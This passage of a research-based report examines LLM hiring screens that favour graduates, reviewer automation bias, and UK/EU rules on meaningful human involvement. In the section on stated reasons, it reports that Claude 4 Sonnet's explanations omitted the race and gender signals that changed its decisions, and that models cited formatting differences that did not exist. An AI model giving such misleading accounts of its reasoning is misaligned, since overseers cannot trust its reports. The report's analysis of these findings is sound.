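| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Llama's 44% accuracy is below chance because the researchers counted refusals to choose as errors. Refusals made up 94% of its errors, and it rarely picked the weaker applicant. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since then may well beat these figures. However, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers started from real CVs from Reddit.

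The most relevant cases for a degree rule are the 202 in which the qualification that differed was educational. The models chose correctly in 85% of these, compared with 81% when the difference was a soft skill such as curiosity. A degree requirement in a job description therefore usually affects the result, even though nobody has programmed a filter.

The test takes the job description's requirements as given, so a model gets credit for preferring the graduate whether or not the job needs a degree. In one example, one CV listed a computer science degree from Harvard, the other read "No education listed", and seven of eight models declined to choose. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the job description required a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the seven models were right if the second applicant's work history was equivalent.

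### How training changes the weight of education

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, measured how much education counts before and after a model learns to follow instructions. They tested nine base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 20 instruction-tuned models, which had also trained on examples of how people want a model to respond. The researchers generated CVs for 177 US occupations, with education, experience and skills that varied independently. Each model chose between the applicants in 70,800 pairs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each qualification affected the log odds of being chosen:

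| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.122 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.522 |

In the instruction-tuned models, each extra year of education raises the odds of being chosen by about 13% (a coefficient of 0.122). Four extra years, roughly the length of a US bachelor's degree, raise the odds by 63%, compared with 9% in the base models. In a second version of the analysis, which accounts separately for applicants with no work experience, the education coefficient rises from 0.021 in the base models to 0.133 in the instruction-tuned models, and the experience coefficient rises from 0.064 to 0.403.

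The base models chose almost at random, and instruction tuning made them respond to every qualification in the CV. In a comparison of ten tuned models with their own base versions, the education coefficient was 352% higher after tuning and the experience coefficient 326% higher. One year of experience was worth about 4.4 years of education before tuning and 4.1 years after it, so the trade-off between them hardly changed. The education figures alone could wrongly suggest that tuning teaches models to prefer graduates.

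The study therefore shows that education influences the choices of tuned models, but not that the models apply a degree requirement. The regression assumes that every year of education adds the same amount, so it can't distinguish a model that gives a small bonus for each year from one that gives a large bonus only for finishing college. The prompts also described the role's requirements, so some of education's influence may come from the job description rather than the training.

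The same training also had effects that employers would not request. Tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled applicants 6% less often than those without a disability. All three effects were much smaller in the base models.

### Where someone studied

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested for a different kind of educational preference, for some colleges over others. The researchers took 400 pairs of real CVs and job descriptions from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League, historically Black, women-only or little known. Twelve models scored how well each CV matched the job, from 1 to 10, giving 384,000 scores.

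The researchers fitted a regression for each occupation, using a method that sets weak effects to zero, and counted the occupations in which an effect remained. By this measure, gender and race mostly no longer affected newer models, but the applicant's college still affected several. It affected Meta's LLaMA 3 in 20% of occupations and its successor, LLaMA 3.1, in 40%.

That increase is in the number of occupations and doesn't measure the size of the effect. For LLaMA 3.1, the average differences between Ivy League colleges and women's or historically Black colleges were at most about 0.03 points on the 10-point scale. Larger effects in opposite directions could be cancelling out in these averages. For GPT-4o, nearly all the differences were zero.

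All the CVs in this comparison named a college, so the study can't show how the models treat people who didn't go to one. It does show that how a model treats education can change between versions. An employer whose supplier replaces the underlying model should repeat its tests, even if the job description and instructions haven't changed.

### Rewriting the instructions

The easiest way to remove a degree requirement is to delete it from the job description and tell the model to give equivalent experience the same credit as a degree. This does not require an engineer, but it is hard to predict how well it will work.

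Small differences in a prompt's wording or format can change a model's accuracy. When Castleman and colleagues had a person rephrase their prompt without changing its meaning, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on average, and from 96% to 69% for one model, Gemma 3 12B. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B ordered applicants correctly 62% of the time with a plain prompt and 78% of the time with the chat format used in its training.

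The most detailed evidence on corrective instructions concerns race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from IT workers and changed only the details that signalled race or gender. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a simple prompt, these instructions worked well, and all four open models tested invited Black and white applicants at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

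They then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but with Meta's details the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

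Other changes interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer can't test every combination of company, job, wording and applicant, but it should at least test the complete prompt it will use, because a shorter version may give a different result.

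Karvonen and Marks didn't test an instruction to ignore degrees. Developers have put more effort into preventing racial and gender bias than most other kinds, and the researchers argue that less-studied biases are probably common too. An instruction about degrees might be just as fragile. Or it might be easier to follow, because an employer can state exactly which experience counts as equivalent to a degree.

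### Removing the education section

Another option is to delete the education section from every CV before giving it to the model, but the model can still infer a degree from related details elsewhere in the CV.

Karvonen and Marks anonymised CVs and added one line saying that the applicant was an active member of a particular college's alumni tech network. That line alone led the open models to favour applicants linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, but an edit aimed specifically at race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was the main cause. The same line would reveal that the applicant had been to college, so someone removing degrees has to check the rest of the CV for such clues.

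A missing section can also affect how a model assesses a CV. In the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler, applicants with no work experience had no experience section. The models penalised them heavily and gave each year of their education about 70% more weight than for other applicants. The penalty partly reflects a real lack of experience, and the study didn't test missing education sections. But the result is a reason to remove the education section from every CV and the degree requirement from the job description at the same time. Otherwise the model may mark every applicant as failing a requirement, or give more weight to any remaining traces of a degree.

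### Extracting facts and scoring them with a formula

An employer can also use the language model only to extract facts from the CV, such as job titles, dates and software used, and have a fixed formula calculate the score. A person can then see the weights again and edit them, as in the previous section. With the hand-edited formula from that section, the model would only have to work out the applicant's years of experience, because the skills score comes from a test.

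The study by Chen and Xiao shows why a fixed formula is attractive. They invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's CV, with the same facts but different wording, structure or layout. Six small open models scored every CV separately, and the researchers checked which applicant in each pair scored higher. Presenting the same facts differently changed the result in 29% to 46% of comparisons. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified people, where even a tiny change in score is enough to change the result. The instability is still a problem for a tool meant to judge what applicants can do.

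A control that looked for fixed phrases and added up the results by formula never changed its decision, because every version of a CV kept those phrases. This confirms that a formula gives the same result when its inputs stay the same, but it doesn't show how accurately a language model would extract facts from real CVs.

Extraction errors can still keep someone from getting an interview. Under the hand-edited formula, an applicant with five years of experience and one test point scores −1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 0 and gets an invitation. If the model misreads the dates and records three years, the score falls to −0.4 and the software rejects them. But a recruiter can check "three years" against the CV in seconds, which is impossible with an unexplained score of 6 out of 10.

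The form should ask for facts rather than judgments. If it asks the model to rate programming ability, the degree may influence the rating, as it can influence the estimates in a concept bottleneck model. The same swap test would reveal this influence.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. An employer could weaken a degree rule by training the model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the degree and have the same score, instead of on the employer's past decisions.

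The evidence that specialised training helps is limited. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by the company Eightfold, compares general language models with a model built for hiring and concludes that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. Eightfold has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such software. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning a general model or of correcting a preference for degrees.

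Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects, as instruction tuning did in the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler. They found that the safety-related training examples for one family of models, Olmo 3, discussed the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or Black people. They think this helps explain why disabled applicants fared worst. If an employer's examples included plenty of experienced programmers without degrees but no former apprentices, the correction might not extend to apprentices. After fine-tuning, the employer needs to repeat all its tests, including those for race, gender and disability.

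### Editing the model's activations

People can instruct a model not to use a piece of information. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information while the model was reading. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. Moving the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept, much as moving north changes your latitude but not your longitude.

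The method has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the attribute, such as descriptions of Black and white people, and average the activations for each set.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
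3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model reads a new CV, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose there are only two activations, the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is b = 2. One applicant's activations are (5, 0), which lie at 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 along the direction. Another's are (3, −1), which lie at 1. The edit moves the first to (4.4, −0.8) and the second to (3.6, −0.2), so both lie at 2. Their positions at right angles to the direction remain 4 and 3, so the model can still use differences between them that are unrelated to the attribute.

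The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. They found the directions using artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then tested the edit on the real CVs. This makes the results more convincing, because the CVs were quite unlike the scenarios used to find the directions.

In the realistic settings where instructions had failed, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in all four open models, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was the alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in the smallest model. In settings that already had little bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

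Few employers could make this change to the criteria themselves, because it requires access to the model's activations. Companies that sell the use of a model over the internet generally don't provide this. An employer would need to run an open model or persuade its supplier to make the edit.

No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for degrees. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender. Finding a direction for degrees should be fairly easy, because anyone can produce thousands of CVs with and without one. Isolating the degree is harder, because the direction that separates graduates from non-graduates might also carry information about technical knowledge or seniority, which an employer may legitimately care about. The edit would then blur those too. The employer would also have to switch off the edit for jobs that legally require a degree.

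Besides the usual swap test, an overseer would therefore have to check that the edited model still prefers applicants with better skills. The overseer could use Castleman and colleagues' pairs for this check, after removing those that differ in education.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Unlike older screening models, a language model can explain its decision in fluent sentences. But a recruiter can't rely on these explanations to find a degree rule, because the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they may not include what actually changed the result.

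Karvonen and Marks found that, in one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female applicants to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. They looked at the 63 CVs for which the decision changed when they altered only the signals of race or gender. These signals must have affected the decisions, but the model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning and gave ordinary professional reasons instead.

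Castleman and colleagues found a similar problem when models chose between two equally qualified applicants. The models sometimes acknowledged that the two were equal, then justified choosing one by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

A model might mention a degree more readily than race, because a degree is an acceptable reason to give, but neither study tested this. An explanation that cites only "limited leadership experience" is therefore poor evidence that the missing degree didn't matter. An explanation that mentions the degree doesn't prove that its absence caused the rejection, since the model might have rejected the same person with a degree.

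Explanations can still suggest what to test. The model that Hoffmann and colleagues studied gave developers lower scores for charging less than the client offered, which is odd if the client only wants a low price. According to the model's explanations, a low rate might indicate limited experience. This gave the researchers a plausible account of a pattern they had already measured. Similarly, an overseer who sees "lacks formal training" in many rejections should run swap tests on those CVs and on a sample of rejections that never mention education.

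## What reviewers do when a tool recommends whom to reject

Most employers that use screening software have a person review the results. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In principle, a reviewer could notice that a tool is rejecting good applicants who lack degrees, and reverse those rejections or report the problem.

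Reviewers can accept a tool's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. They can also do the opposite and ignore its advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Researchers have found both tendencies in hiring experiments.

### How closely people follow a biased tool

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a tool that prefers applicants of one race. They recruited participants in the US through a website for paid studies and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

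Each scenario showed a job description and five CVs, and the participant had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who passed over the fifth applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group got two of the three places.

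Participants did the first scenario without AI. In the other three they saw recommendations that the researchers had set in advance. The neutral ones recommended one applicant from each group. The moderately biased ones favoured white applicants about as strongly as three real language models had in a simulation, or favoured the other group by the same amount. The severely biased ones recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For the well-paid jobs, the results were:

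| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, and they followed the severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. For the low-paid jobs, the figure was about 85%.

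Because the four applicants were equally good, the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a weaker applicant on a tool's recommendation. But ties are common when hundreds of qualified people apply, and a tool that breaks every tie the same way can exclude a lot of them. Professional recruiters might be more careful than the participants. The researchers left 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios out of the analysis because the participant chose the unqualified applicant.

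Distrusting the tool only partly protected people from its bias. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. Perhaps these participants recognised the stereotypes and resisted them. People may be less alert to a preference for graduates, because few think of it as a prejudice.

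About half of the participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a race and a level of status, and some employers use it in bias training. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but this is only a trend, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Their test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded about stereotypes, and a reminder about race would not necessarily make anyone think about degrees.

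### Professionals who often ignored the tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a similar experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the hiring version, members of the public first added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each HR professional then made 12 hiring choices, each between two of these people. The professionals saw each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

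A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used all six details and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the advice much less closely than the participants in Washington's experiment did. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion.

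The generic AI still changed who got hired. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the professionals' own nationality bias.

A weak influence can have a large total effect if it always works in the same direction. Suppose a tool that prefers graduates changes a recruiter's mind in one of every 20 close decisions. Over 1,000 close decisions, 50 non-graduates lose an interview to a graduate, even though the recruiters could truthfully say that they usually make up their own minds.

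The two experiments may have had different results because the JRC's applicants were not equally qualified, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose between them. People may also follow a tool selectively. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the JRC study, cites research in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their own professional judgement. A recruiter who already thinks graduates are better would have little reason to question a tool that recommends rejecting applicants without degrees.

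The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees were few and had volunteered, but their attitude is easy to understand. A recruiter who believes the company wants graduates may feel that reversing a rejection means disobeying an instruction, even if nobody gave one.

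### Why a more accurate tool may get less scrutiny

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people check a tool less carefully when they know it is good. His model treats checking as a cost. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and the effort of reading a CV properly costs 0.2 but always leads to the right answer. The recruiter can expect 0.8 from checking, and compares this with the chance that the tool is right:

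| Tool's accuracy | Expected value of following it | Expected value of checking | What the recruiter does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.80 | Checks | 100% |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.80 | Follows the tool | 85% |

The recruiter acts sensibly in both rows, but the better tool leads to worse decisions. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they check, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

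To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. They had to select every applicant whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no tool or a tool that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. Recruiters assessed the first four applications without the tool and practised with it on the next eight, learning after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the last 32.

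Recruiters with the 85% tool made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% tool, who spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the tool's recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, probably because they had more to add when they paid attention. The problem occurred even though everyone could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an average hourly rate of about $40.

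This is a poor reason to buy a worse tool, since a worse tool will make more of the mistakes that reviewers miss. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, which is too short to show a lasting loss of skill, though Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account by the writer Ethan Mollick that says the recruiters with good AI became "less skilled in their own judgment".

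High average accuracy can also hide a degree rule. Suppose 10% of applicants have no degree, and a tool makes the wrong decision for 40% of them but for only 1% of graduates. Overall, about 95% of its decisions are correct. A recruiter who checks a few decisions will mostly see correct ones, and may stop checking before reaching the wrong decisions about non-graduates.

### Recruiters who also searched for themselves

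The most encouraging evidence comes from everyday work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, a tool has first shown them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. They can look through this list or skip it, then search the database themselves if they wish. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

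They measured gender balance using the calculation behind the four-fifths rule, dividing the selection rate for women's CVs in the database by the rate for men's. A ratio of 1 means that women's and men's CVs were equally likely to be selected.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The tool's top recommendations, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
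| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves contacted the most balanced groups. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention helped. In these jobs the ratio was 0.734 for the CVs shown to recruiters, 0.783 for those they opened, and 0.854 for the people they contacted. The ratio also varied from month to month, perhaps because managers told recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so replacing a few of them would have made little difference.

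Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so it is hard to know what effect the list had. In the database, about 81% of electricians' CVs belong to men and 78% of secretaries' CVs to women. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including those without relevant qualifications. If recruiters looked at the list more often for secretarial jobs, their contacts would include more women even if the list had no influence on them.

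The tool's results allow a rough check, because it made a list for every job, even when the recruiter skipped it. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't. So the two sets of jobs already differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose whom to contact. The ratio among the people contacted differed by about 0.04, so most of that gap could come from the kinds of jobs involved.

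Comparisons within the same jobs avoid this problem. Where recruiters looked at the list, the group they contacted from it was more balanced (0.791) than the tool's top recommendations (0.710). Their own searches for those jobs were even more balanced. This is good evidence that the recruiters partly corrected the tool, but it doesn't show that the list improved their later searches.

Jobindex had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters since 2021, so the recruiters probably weren't counting women as they worked. The study doesn't explain how they achieved a better gender balance. Unlike many reviewers, they could also search for people the tool had left out. A recruiter who receives only the applications that passed a filter can reject more people but can't bring back anyone the filter removed.

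### Staff who could overrule a score but rarely did

The Polish job-centre software mentioned earlier determined what help real people could get, unlike the tools in the experiments. Every job centre in the country had to use it, and its inputs included education.

The software combined details from a person's registration with their interview answers and gave each detail and answer a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. Based on their total scores, 2% of people fell into the first of three profiles, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. People in the third profile lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The government did not publish how the scoring worked.

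Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the campaign group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to overrule the software even when they were critical of it. Government policy and the way job centres were run contributed to this reluctance. A later study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), adds staff professionalism and the technology itself to these causes.

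Some advisers also worked around the software without openly correcting it. An adviser who knew how the scoring worked could, for example, record a slightly different answer to give the person a better profile. This may help that person, but the records then show that the score was correct and the adviser agreed with it. A low override rate can therefore mean that a tool is accurate, that staff are afraid to correct it, or that they work around it, and finding out which requires asking the staff.

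Poland's government withdrew the system in 2019 because the country's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards. The Tribunal did not decide whether the scores were accurate or fair. But its ruling changed the outcome for everyone, which several years of occasional overrides had not done.

### How far this applies to degrees

None of these studies tests a degree rule. The Washington experiment was about race, the Jobindex study was about gender, and Dell'Acqua measured only accuracy. The Polish software used education along with many other details, and the research on overrides doesn't separate education's effect from theirs.

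The JRC study comes closest to the degree example, because its professionals saw each applicant's level of education. They rated it among the most important details, along with income and the interview. But the researchers treated education as a legitimate reason to prefer someone, and even the fair AI used it. A tool could therefore pass this kind of fairness test and still reject everyone without a degree.

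Reviewers may be less likely to question a degree rule than a racial bias. Most people know that they shouldn't choose applicants by race, while many employers still openly ask for degrees. Reviewers are also likely to be graduates, as were 94% of the professionals in the JRC study. The German and Italian participants in that study each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and graduates may similarly favour graduates, although the study didn't test this.

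However, a degree requirement is easier to see than a bias that depends on subtle wording, and a recruiter can usually judge whether the work needs a degree. Reviewers may be quite good at spotting rejected applicants with plenty of experience if their employer clearly tells them that experience counts as much as a degree. The studies give no reason to expect this without such an instruction.

### Why single files can hide the pattern

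A reviewer may read every file carefully and still miss a rule that is obvious in the totals. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and half of them have degrees. The tool rejects 200 graduates and 400 non-graduates, so non-graduates are twice as likely to be rejected.

A reviewer who reads ten of these rejections at random will typically find six or seven non-graduates. This is weak evidence of a problem, because a tool that ignored degrees would also produce seven or more about 17% of the time. Across all 600 rejections, that tool would reject about 300 non-graduates on average and would almost never reject 400 or more.

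Reading more rejections does not fully solve the problem, because the reviewer also needs to know who applied. If two-thirds of applicants had no degree, two-thirds of the rejections would go to non-graduates even if the tool treated everyone the same. The random samples described earlier can show that the tool rejects strong candidates, but reviewers need to compare non-graduates with graduates to tell whether it treats them differently.

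Each rejection may also look reasonable by itself. Rejecting a non-graduate with two years of experience and an average test score is not an obvious mistake. The unfairness becomes clear only when a reviewer compares that applicant with a graduate who had the same experience and test score but got an interview, and a colleague may be reviewing the graduate's file.

A complete bar on applicants without degrees should be easier to notice among the people who pass. If half of the successful applicants would normally lack degrees, the chance that ten in a row are all graduates is about one in 1,000. But a recruiter who sees only successful applications may assume that nobody without a degree applied. Even recruiters who see the pattern may still follow the tool. In the Washington experiment, the severely biased recommendations visibly favoured one race on a single screen, and most participants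 followed them.

### Working conditions that help reviewers

The research gives better evidence about why review fails than about which improvements work. Most of the measures below are reasonable responses to problems the studies found, but few of the researchers tested them directly.

Reviewers need enough time, and checking should take as little effort as possible. In Dell'Acqua's model, reducing the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.1 would make it worthwhile to check the 85% tool as well. An employer could reduce the effort by showing the relevant experience next to the job's requirements, so that the recruiter doesn't have to search through the CV. Giving each person fewer files would also help. Reviewers in the Washington experiment had four minutes for five CVs, less than a minute each, and the researchers chose this limit to resemble real screening.

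It may also help to have reviewers make a first judgement before they see the tool's result. Participants in Washington's experiment treated the groups about equally when they had no recommendations. The researchers didn't test showing people the recommendation after they had chosen, so some might still change their minds to match it.

The JRC's professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override. "Use your judgement" gives a cautious employee little protection. An instruction such as "invite anyone with three years of relevant experience, whatever their education" tells reviewers what the company wants, which matters because they tend to put its interests first. Managers then have to accept the results. If they question every override but never a decision that follows the tool, staff will soon learn that it is safer to agree with it.

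Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right, and the JRC's participants complained that they had no way to. But because of the selective labels problem, feedback based only on people who passed the filter could make the degree rule look better than it is.

Employers should record each override and the reason for it. If recruiters reverse 40 rejections in a month and 30 of those applicants have no degree, the person responsible for the tool has good reason to run swap tests. Without a record, that pattern would be easy to miss. Someone should also review the overrides, because the JRC found that professionals sometimes rejected a fair tool's advice in favour of their own preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

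Finally, somebody has to check the totals after the reviewers decide, since testing the software alone can't show what people do with its advice. WIDE+ (2025) describes an equality monitoring protocol from FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, which recognised that even well-tested systems may discriminate once employers use them. To find a degree rule, the employer would compare the results for graduates and non-graduates after the tool's recommendation and again after the human review. If the tool recommends 10% of non-graduates and 40% of graduates, and the reviewers approve 12% and 40%, the review has barely changed the result. The employer then needs to change the tool's criteria, because asking the same reviewers to try harder is unlikely to close a gap of 28 percentage points.

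## What UK and EU law ask of the person in the process

Under UK and EU data protection law, a rejected applicant's rights depend on whether a person had real influence on the rejection. The main rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU and has since amended. The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that supply and use screening tools, but most of the duties discussed here don't apply until December 2027.

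### What the ICO heard from employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automation in their recruitment. Most thought people made the decisions and the tools only helped. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concluded that many employers were probably letting the software decide.

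Typically, a tool scored how well each candidate fitted the job, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went forward. But managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when many people applied.

The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* in the ICO's report describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them. By the same reasoning, rejecting an amber candidate whose answers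 nobody read would also be a solely automated decision.

Two applicants for the same job can therefore get very different treatment. A tool that had learned a degree rule would mark non-graduates red, so the applicants who most need a person to consider their experience would be the least likely to have it considered.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or publish a count of how many were rubber-stamping. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse among other employers. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

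### A person in every decision

Under the UK GDPR, as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so the ICO has proposed criteria in draft guidance.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

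- review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have enough training to understand the tool's logic, results, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data behind the result.

For recruitment, the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* adds that a person should choose whom to interview when several candidates have similar qualifications, and should not give the tool's recommendation disproportionate weight.

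The last requirement is the hardest to check. Participants in the Washington experiment had the CVs in front of them but still mostly followed biased recommendations. This would not have been clear from any single choice, because careful reviewers often agree with a tool too. The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. These records would be more useful if they also showed how often reviewers disagreed with the tool, and about which candidates.

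Designing the tool is one of two kinds of work that could help non-graduates a great deal but don't count as involvement in a decision. Managers and psychologists often help to configure a scoring model, but the ICO points out that they do this long before anyone applies, so they can't alter a particular result. An engineer who removes a degree rule and tests the edit may open the job to thousands of people, but isn't legally involved in the decision about any of them.

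Spot-checking leaves some decisions unchecked. If someone reads a random sample of 59 out of 600 rejections, the other 541 are still solely automated, even if the sample reveals a problem with the tool. Conversely, reviewers could read all 600 files carefully enough to satisfy the ICO and still miss the degree rule.

One person would also need 40 hours to read every application for an average position in the pymetrics data, at a minute each. The ICO lets an employer either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the tool is deciding and give applicants certain safeguards. Large employers will probably find the safeguards cheaper.

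The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft between 31 March and 29 May 2026. The previous version remains available in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) until the new one is ready. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a formal code of practice (Arnold & Porter, *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). The criteria could therefore change, but the definition in the Act already applies.

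### The safeguards when a tool decides alone

The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines solely automated decisions and "significant" ones, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone |
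| 22B | Restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity |
| 22C | Sets out the safeguards for significant automated decisions |
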